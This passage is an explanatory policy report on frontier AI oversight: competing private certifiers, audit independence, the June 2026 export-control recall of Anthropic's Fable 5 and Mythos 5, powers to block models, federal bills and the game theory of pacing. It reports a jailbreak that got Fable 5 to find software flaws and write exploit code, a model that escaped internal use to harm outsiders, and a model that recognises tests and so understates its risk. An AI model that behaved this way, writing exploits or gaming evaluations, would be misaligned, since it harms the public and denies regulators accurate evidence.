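Neither body appeared to be operating by early December. The three companies had hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. FARO would need the federal government to give it a supervisor and enforceable powers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Dario Amodei's September essay.

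Amodei does not seem to think a private body is enough. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman all wanted one body to set standards and certify compliance, but that Amodei also wanted a federal agency able to block a release. On November 30, Amodei called on Congress to consider making independent audits mandatory, arguing that only a legal requirement would ensure that every company complied.

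### Ball's plan for competing certifiers

A single industry body might become slow or fall under its largest members' control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several private certifiers that would compete for developers' business.

A state legislature or Congress would first create a commission to license the certifiers. In the federal version, some seats would go to officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress and the president would appoint the other members. The commission would judge whether each applicant had the necessary technical skill and was independent of the industry. It would not have broad power to write rules.

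Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose a certifier or stay out of the system. If the developer met the standards, the certifier would certify it and audit it once a year. The commission would periodically audit the certifiers, and could refuse to renew a certifier's licence or revoke it for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

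In return for joining, the developer would receive a safe harbour, or protection from certain lawsuits. It would cover tort claims, which seek compensation for injury or damage, but only for harm caused by someone else's misuse of a model. If a criminal used a certified model to wreck a hospital's network, for example, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw the protection from a developer that stopped meeting its standards.

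The safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Ball explicitly keeps developers liable when a model they are using internally escapes and harms outsiders. His bargain therefore preserves developers' legal incentive to prevent loss of control, but weakens their incentive to prevent cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

#### Why give developers protection

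Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company for carrying the fraudster's calls, because people use telephones for everything and no company could pay for all the resulting harm. He also fears that judges and juries with no AI expertise would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. Tort law is also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball reports that only about half the money awarded reaches the victims.

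The comparison with telephones is weaker for a model that gives expert help to a criminal. Unlike a phone line, the model can troubleshoot a failed experiment, and its developer can train it to refuse. The safe harbour would also leave many victims without compensation, since the person who misused the model may be unable to pay or impossible to find.

Ball suggests softer versions that would reduce this problem. The safe harbour could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. He warns that some companies might not join if the protection were weaker.

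#### When it pays to join

A simple formula gives a developer's expected yearly cost:

*Yearly cost = cost of certification + (share of liability left × chance of harm × damages)*

The following figures are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a customer's misuse of a model causes $2 billion of damage, and that a developer without a certificate would have to pay for it. That developer's expected liability is 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million a year. A certificate removes 90% of that liability. The remaining 10% allows for cases in which a court finds recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

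The developer can choose between two certifiers. The strict one costs $15 million a year, including $12 million of extra safety work that halves the chance of harm. The lax one costs $5 million and does not change the chance of harm.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year | No certificate | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of certification | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Expected harm from misuse | 40 | 20 | 40 |
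| Part of the harm the developer pays for | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Part of the harm left with victims | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Developer's total cost | 40 | 17 | 9 |

The developer gains by joining with either certifier, but the lax one saves it another $8 million. Expected harm to the public is twice as high with the lax certifier as with the strict one. If several developers made the same calculation, the strict certifier would lose its customers and have to lower its standards or close.

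The safe harbour also weakens the developer's own incentive to do safety work. Without a certificate, spending $12 million on safety work would save the developer $20 million in expected liability, so the work would be worth doing. With the lax certificate, the same work would save it only $2 million. The certifier's standards therefore have to replace the pressure from the threat of lawsuits.

A small company might lose money by joining. If its assets were worth $100 million, it could not lose more than that in court, so its expected liability would be about $2 million a year. Even the lax certificate would cost more than it saved. An opt-in system therefore appeals most to companies with large assets to lose, although a small company's model could still do $2 billion of damage, particularly if the company had published the weights.

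#### Safeguards against a race to the bottom

Ball expects competition among certifiers to lower costs and encourage better methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance. A respected certificate might also help a developer win business customers, which would give developers a reason to choose a strict certifier. But he recognises the danger that certifiers will compete by lowering their standards, and his main answer is a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer that the certifier covers loses its safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore want to avoid a lax certifier.

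With the invented figures, losing the safe harbour for a year would raise the expected liability of the lax certifier's customer by $36 million, from $4 million to $40 million. The lax certifier is $8 million cheaper, so the customer would switch only if it put the yearly chance of revocation above 8 ÷ 36, or about 22%. The real chance would probably be much lower, because Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

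The threat of revocation would also be weaker if most of the industry had moved to one lax certifier. Revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do it. A legislature could strengthen the penalty by letting victims of the incident that led to the revocation sue the developer responsible. That developer could then lose up to $2 billion, so even a small chance of revocation would matter.

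His other safeguards deal with the certifiers' staff, some of whom would probably come from AI companies. The law could require staff to sell their shares in developers, keep recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limit the proportion of staff with an industry background. Lawmakers could later judge certifiers by results, such as the number of harmful incidents among the companies they cover. That measure would work better for ordinary cyberattacks than for bioterrorism, where a lax certifier might have no incidents on its record until the first disaster.

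### State legislation in California and Illinois

Ball designed his plan so that a state could adopt it, and the 2025 version of California's SB 813 had much the same structure. The bill would have let the state's attorney general authorise private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

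The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to register with a state agency, with registration due to open by January 2027. It would also have given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. This is a much lighter requirement than a licence, because registration identifies auditors without establishing that they are competent. Bills can change a great deal before a final vote, so both texts are more useful as designs than as a guide to developers' current duties.

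Illinois takes a more direct approach in SB 315, which requires audits. A mandatory audit does not need a safe harbour to attract developers, and it covers companies that would not find it worthwhile to opt in. OpenAI supports this approach in principle. Pielemeier and colleagues report that the company wants every state law to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting.

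### Government examiners first, private ones later

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts with government examiners because ARI does not think a healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

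Each developer would still write its own safety framework, but the framework would have to meet minimum federal standards and cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, the automation of AI research and loss of control. The regulator would update the standards periodically and could change the technical requirements, but could not reduce the margin of safety. A company could therefore no longer weaken its promises whenever it liked, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

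ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. A company that promises one day of biological testing and carries it out has followed its framework, even if the job needs a month. In ARI's plan, private verifiers may eventually check compliance, but only the government ever judges whether a framework is good enough. FARO's early audits would check only compliance.

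Private verifiers would enter gradually, one area of risk at a time:

1. At first, government staff carry out every examination.
2. Once the regulator certifies that enough competent verifiers exist in an area, each developer also chooses an accredited verifier to examine it there.
3. In the final phase, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another.

A marked difference between two examiners' findings would trigger a review. The government would also keep conducting some examinations in every area so that its staff could still recognise poor private work.

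ARI rejects Ball's central bargain. Passing an examination would give a developer no protection from lawsuits, so the developer would still have a financial reason to be careful. Verifiers might receive limited legal protection while the government was examining the same risks, but they would lose it once the public relied mainly on their work. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

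The plan's weak point is that it depends on government staff. CAISI is already short of money and leadership, and ARI admits that even a well-funded government probably could not keep up with continuous examinations as the number of developers and risks grew. Ball would cite this as a reason to license private certifiers now. But a commission that couldn't examine a model itself would struggle to tell a good certifier from a lax one, so it seems safer to build some government expertise first, provided Congress funds the work it assigns.

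### Who chooses the auditor, who pays and what it checks

Developers choose their own auditors under the White House accord and would hire their own under Google's plan for FARO. An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to write a lenient report. Londono counts the developers' choice of auditor under the accord as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

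Google adds protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and companies could respond to the findings and propose repairs before the report became final. The report would then go to FARO in confidence. Confidentiality is reasonable for details that could help an attacker. The limit on documents is harder to justify, because some of the best evidence about the July breach came from agents' transcripts and internal alerts that nobody would have thought to put on a standard list. Letting companies propose repairs first is useful as long as the final report records the original fault. Otherwise FARO might never learn that a company kept making the same mistake.

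Critics often focus on who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft federal bill would use independent evaluators under the Commerce Department, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that AI companies could end up paying their salaries. But brokerage firms also pay for FINRA. Industry money does less harm when the company can't choose the examiner or withhold the fee. ARI would therefore have developers pay into a regulator-run fund that pays the verifiers.

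Anthropic has proposed assigning auditors to developers at random. A regulator would draw each developer's auditor from a list of qualified candidates, so auditors could not win work by pleasing developers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also much easier than rechecking a judgement that a model is safe.

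Random assignment also needs a fair number of good auditors. If only two organisations can properly test a model's knowledge of virology, choosing between them at random will not make either much more independent. ARI's proposed limit on how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer has a similar problem. With a limit of 20%, a verifier would need at least five clients of equal size, and by Brookings' count there may be only five large developers, so verifiers would probably need other kinds of work as well. ARI would also rotate examiners periodically, which prevents them from becoming too friendly with a company but loses knowledge that may have taken months to acquire.

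The supervising body can also have conflicts of interest. According to 李, the planners of the Standards Authority considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. The authority would certify auditors, and METR already evaluates Anthropic. If Barnes took the role, she would have to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

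Even a well-chosen auditor can only report what it finds. In Ball's system, the certifier can withdraw the safe harbour after a failed audit, which makes a release more expensive but does not prevent it. ARI leaves all binding penalties to the government, along with the power to stop a release in an emergency.

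## Legal power to license, block or recall a model

When an auditor reports that a model is dangerous, someone still needs the legal power to keep it off the market. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models under a law that Congress wrote for exports. The dispute that followed is the best guide so far to what a law for blocking dangerous models should contain.

### Four powers over a model

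Licensing before training makes it illegal to start a large training run without permission. This can prevent harm that begins inside the company, such as the Hugging Face breach. But officials have to decide before the model exists, so they can judge only the size of the run, the company's security and its plans.

Under an approval rule, a developer must convince an official that a finished model is safe enough before releasing it. Under a blocking power, the developer can release the model unless the government forbids it, so officials have to notice the danger and prove it. An understaffed agency delays safe models if it has to approve each one, and lets dangerous models be released unexamined if it only has the power to block them.

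Recall means ordering a developer to withdraw a model that people already use. By then officials may have evidence of real misuse, which is a better basis for a decision than a prediction. But hospitals, banks and security teams may also have built the model into their work, so a mistaken recall can do more damage than a mistaken delay to a model's release.

#### Why recall fails for open-weight models

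A recall works only while the developer can cut off access. Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its own services and three cloud companies, so it could switch the model off for everyone. But every download of an open-weight model is a complete copy that runs without the developer's help. Nobody has a list of the copies, and users can alter the model and publish it again under another name. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, while an attacker who had saved a copy could keep using it.

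Officials therefore have to use their power before the developer publishes the weights, and they cannot undo a wrong approval. A legislature could reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety for publishing weights than for opening an online service. It could also require a period of closed use first, so that testers can find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. Neither rule would do much about a foreign company that published its weights from abroad.

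### The takedown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. A day later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an essay in which Dario Amodei argued that the executive order on testing should make tests mandatory rather than voluntary.

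On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone, in effect recalling them worldwide three days after the release.

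The department eased the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a June 26 letter that let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

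#### The evidence against Fable 5

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no added capability, because the same help was already available from other models.

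Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play the report down. In its June 12 statement, which IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprints, Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak and said that no tester had found a universal one, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous skills. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but it conceded that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

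The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters, so a broad jailbreak would have made those skills available to any customer. On June 12 officials may not have known how far Amazon's technique extended. That uncertainty could justify holding the model back for a few days while someone checked, but it is a weak basis for an order with no end date.

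The order's treatment of Mythos 5 is harder to explain on this evidence. Amazon's technique bypassed filters that Mythos 5 mostly lacked, and the model's few users were defenders whom Anthropic had already chosen. The department may have worried separately that foreign spies would obtain the model, but the Amazon report would be irrelevant to that concern.

In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic maintains that the behaviour it now blocks was routine defensive work, so the gain in safety may be small.

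#### The legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the Commerce Department's two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

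The department stretched both grounds. It had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than the weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national.

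Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI through the cloud.

Private letters of this kind are fairly common in export control. The department has often used them to stop chip shipments to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They suit a single shipment much better than a product with hundreds of millions of users. Because the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic, some people suspected a grudge. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February.

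#### What a set procedure would have changed

In its statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block models, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product on this scale, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked when officials had first told Anthropic of their concern and whether they had given the company a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, what evidence would lead the department to lift the order, who would decide, and whether the department had carried out the consultation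 and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. A good procedure would settle most of these questions in advance.

If officials had been required to compare Fable 5 with other models before acting, they could have learned within days that much weaker models produced the same exploit. With notice of the problem, Anthropic could have started on its new filter while the model stayed in use. A law about releases, unlike one about exports, could also have let officials restrict only the risky function, or let vetted users keep Mythos 5.

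Notice is dangerous in an emergency, though. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, a two-week wait would have given attackers time to copy it. A law could allow an immediate order that lapses after, say, seven days unless officials produce their evidence. A procedure also would not have settled an honest disagreement about how much risk is too much. Officials who think any jailbreak of such a model is intolerable could follow every step and still order the recall.

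There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A common scale would be useful to a regulator, but the companies that sell the models should not make the final decision about which jailbreaks count as serious.

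Some of the rules the two sides improvised in June, in what Hersman calls a "pickup game", are already spreading. On June 26, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. In practice, this is approval before release, without a statute, a published test or a right of appeal.

### Who would decide, and on what grounds

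Anthropic (2026) sets out a range of options in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it published shortly before the takedown. Developers would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and an independent evaluator would review the results. A government agency could then act if it found one of four things:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
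- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the fault, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for any of these. In an emergency, the agency could act at once, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

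Another optional safeguard would limit the agency to the four findings, so that it could not act on its own assessment of risk. This would have protected Anthropic in June, because Amazon's report was neither Anthropic's own assessment nor an independent evaluation under the plan. But it would also prevent the agency from acting if an outsider or an intelligence service found a serious danger that the evaluator had missed. A better version would let the agency order a new evaluation in response to such a report and hold the model back in the meantime.

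In 2023 Microsoft proposed a stricter plan, summarised by Pielemeier and colleagues, under which a new regulator would license both the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect a system that misbehaved. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, which could not release a model without a licence. Licensing data centres is practical because a building that uses as much power as a town is hard to hide. However, regulators would learn little from it about what a particular model trained there can do.

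*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November proposal, draws on how the United States handles nuclear material and dangerous germs. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level. Unlike the embedded evaluators now at Anthropic, they would be public officials, with full access to facilities and models.

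Hazard levels are attractive because a developer would know in advance what a more dangerous model required, just as a biology laboratory knows what equipment it needs before it handles a deadlier virus. But a model's level could change with new software tools or a new way of prompting it, whereas a virus has fairly stable properties. Six months is also optimistic because agreed measures for loss of control are probably years away, as Khan argued in objecting to OpenAI's blueprint. A larger gap is that the framework does not say who could stop a release if an examiner found the safeguards inadequate. It does propose penalties, but mainly for defence contractors that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore them.

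The European Union's AI Act already includes a power to recall models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

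The Act does not require approval before release. It also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would have given regulators little control over the OpenAI research model behind most of the July breach. The Commission's orders apply only in Europe. In June, the Commission could have cut off Europeans' access to Fable 5, but it had no power to restore that access.

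| | What lets officials act | Who decides | Standard of proof | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter of June 12 | Risk that foreign military intelligence obtains the model | Commerce Secretary | "Unacceptable risk" | None published | Lawsuit after the order takes effect |
| Anthropic's plan | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of serious danger | Agency, or a court at its request | "Significant risk", found by the developer or evaluator | Emergency orders can lapse without court approval | Fast-track review by a court |
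| Hazard levels | Safeguards too weak for the model's level | Agencies set levels and examiners check them; no stated power to block | None stated | Six months to publish the levels | None stated |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or systemic risk | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" for orders to reduce a risk | None fixed | EU courts |

Anthropic's plan is the most complete of the American designs. Its weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold for "significant risk", so two competent evaluators could read the same results and disagree about whether the agency may act.

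### Regulating models or regulating companies

A blocking order has to name a model, but a law can attach its everyday duties either to models or to the companies that make them. A model-based law applies to systems that pass a set limit, such as California's 10²⁶ operations. A company-based law applies to developers above a certain size and covers how they train, guard and use all their frontier models. Dean Ball, who designed the plan for competing certifiers, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for the company-based approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

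Much of the evidence from 2026 favours duties on companies. OpenAI's handling of the June alert, for example, was a failure of staff and procedures. Models also change under the same name, as Mythos Preview did. A regulator that oversees the company would not have to argue about whether a stronger version was a new model. Spending is also easier to measure than capability, because accountants already check it.

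The drawback of exempting small companies is that they can also make dangerous models. Anthropic's plan covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with a research budget of $400 million and hardly any sales could exceed the computing threshold, publish the model's weights and have no obligations under the plan.

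The two approaches are compatible if they serve different purposes. Continuous duties, such as security, incident reports and access for examiners, make sense only for companies large enough to meet them. The power to block can be wider, covering any model that credible tests show can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, whoever made it. Small developers would then have no yearly paperwork, but their size would not exempt them from a block. Officials would still need some way to learn about such a model in time to block it, perhaps through the cloud companies that rent out the computers.

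### When blocking is worth the cost

Blocking a release is justified when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the delay:

*probability of harm × harm averted > cost of delay*

In this invented example, a one-month delay costs the developer and its customers $300 million. If the model goes on sale now, it might lead to a $30 billion cyberattack that a month of repairs and better safeguards would have prevented. The break-even probability of such an attack is $300 million ÷ $30 billion, or 1%.

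| Invented probability of the attack | Expected harm averted | Net result of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $3 million | Loss of $297 million |
| 0.1% | $30 million | Loss of $270 million |
| 1% | $300 million | Break-even |
| 10% | $3 billion | Gain of $2.7 billion |

An error in the estimated cost of delay matters fairly little. If the true cost were $600 million, the break-even probability would rise only from 1% to 2%. Estimates of the probability of harm can differ by a factor of a thousand, and over that range blocking goes from an expensive mistake to clearly worthwhile. The size of the harm is also uncertain, especially for an epidemic, but past cyberattacks give some idea of what another would cost. The probability is harder to estimate because an unreleased model has no record of past attacks.

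Averaging the experts' opinions does not remove the problem. If three equally trusted experts put the probability at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, the expected harm averted is $1.11 billion, and the agency should block the release. Without the most worried expert, the average falls to 0.55% and the expected harm averted to $165 million, so the agency should allow it. The decision depends almost entirely on whether the agency consults that expert and whether that expert is right. Officials also cannot use the percentages from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, because those describe the chance of a catastrophe from a whole class of risks over five years, while a regulator needs to know how much one release would change that chance.

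"Harm averted" should count only the harm that criminals could not do with another model. Suppose that models already on sale would work just as well for the attacker in 19 cases out of 20. Blocking the model would then avert one-twentieth of the harm, or $1.5 billion, and the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 20%. Anthropic's complaint about June relies on the same reasoning. If eight other models could write the same exploit, taking Fable 5 away prevented very little harm, however worrying the exploit was.

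The probability matters most and is the least certain, so time to investigate it can be valuable. In the invented case, a one-week hold costs about $75 million. If tests during that week show that the probability is really 0.1%, the agency can release the model and save the remaining $225 million, while giving up roughly $30 million in expected protection. If they point to 10%, it can extend the hold. A short order with a fixed end, followed by a test for the particular danger, is therefore often better than either an immediate release or an indefinite ban. However, the tests have to be informative, and a model that recognises them may make the probability look lower than it is.

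### Federal legislation

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a formal bill is introduced.

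The Senate seemed close to something stronger. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators. The draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

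That last provision divides people who otherwise want the same thing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before internal or public use. They wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic would accept a federal regime replacing state laws on catastrophic risk only if it were at least as strong as Anthropic's own most demanding proposals. The companies have a fair point that fifty different tests for one model would be wasteful. But a federal power to block models is less useful than California's present law if the agency that holds the power never has the staff to use it.

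A bill that would have made government review mandatory stalled in the Senate on September 29, the day of the White House accord. A week later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation on catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In an essay of November 30, Amodei again asked for government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

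Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, their bill would make companies suspend advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety requirements. This comes closest to licensing before training, except that every developer would have to stop at the outset. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. The government could break up companies that violated the law, and executives could go to prison for decades. TechRadar notes that it is difficult to write a legal definition of superintelligence that a regulator could apply. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January.

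#### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts 56 Democratic seats out of 100 in the Senate and at least 250 out of 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority delay a bill indefinitely. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, four Republicans would be enough. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led some of the calls for action. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, also hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

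The president's veto is a much higher barrier. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, sponsors would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to defy a president of their own party. Wiblin doubts that sponsors can find that many at the present level of concern, unless they weaken the bill until it does little.

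He sees better prospects for measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from theft, or for AI provisions in bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. His main candidate is more money for CAISI. Congress could also add a blocking power to such a bill, but negotiators on a defence bill have little time for questions about evidence and appeals, which the June letter left unanswered.

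## Slowing development by agreement among companies and governments

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Blocking one dangerous model does not slow work on the next, and by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for rules that would. Pacing the whole industry requires an agreement or a law, because a company that slows down alone may simply lose its lead to a rival.

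### How pacing differs from a ban or a delay

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a stated level of capability. Pacing delays such AI, whereas a permanent ban, such as the one on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill, would stop developers from ever building it. Some proposals fall in between, such as a Future of Life Institute letter with over 50,000 signatures, reported in *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until certain conditions hold. If developers could meet those conditions, this would be a very strict form of pacing.

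A release delay keeps a finished model from customers, but the company's staff can still use it, even to build its successor, so capabilities may grow as fast as before. A pause by one company, like OpenAI's in September, slows that company's training, but frontier capabilities will still advance if its rivals continue.

### Why companies race when they would rather not

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two people each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

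Two equally capable companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race for the next three months. If they go at the same speed, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $15 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, and both companies would lose customers if either had one. Each company's expected loss from accidents is $2 billion if both slow down, $5 billion if one races and $8 billion if both race. The table shows each company's earnings minus this loss.

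| Invented payoffs for one quarter, in billions of dollars | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A loses 1, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B loses 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by racing, whether or not B races. If B slows down, A gets $10 billion by racing and $8 billion by slowing. If B races, A gets $2 billion by racing and loses $1 billion by slowing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get $2 billion each, even though each would get $8 billion if both slowed down.

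A promise to slow down doesn't change this, because each company still gains by breaking it. A penalty changes it if

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from racing*

The gain from racing is $2 billion when the rival slows down and $3 billion when the rival also races. An expected penalty above $3 billion therefore makes slowing down the better choice in both cases. The fine has to be more than $6 billion if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than $30 billion if they catch one in ten, which some developers could not pay. An expected penalty between $2 billion and $3 billion would work only if each company trusted the other to slow down.

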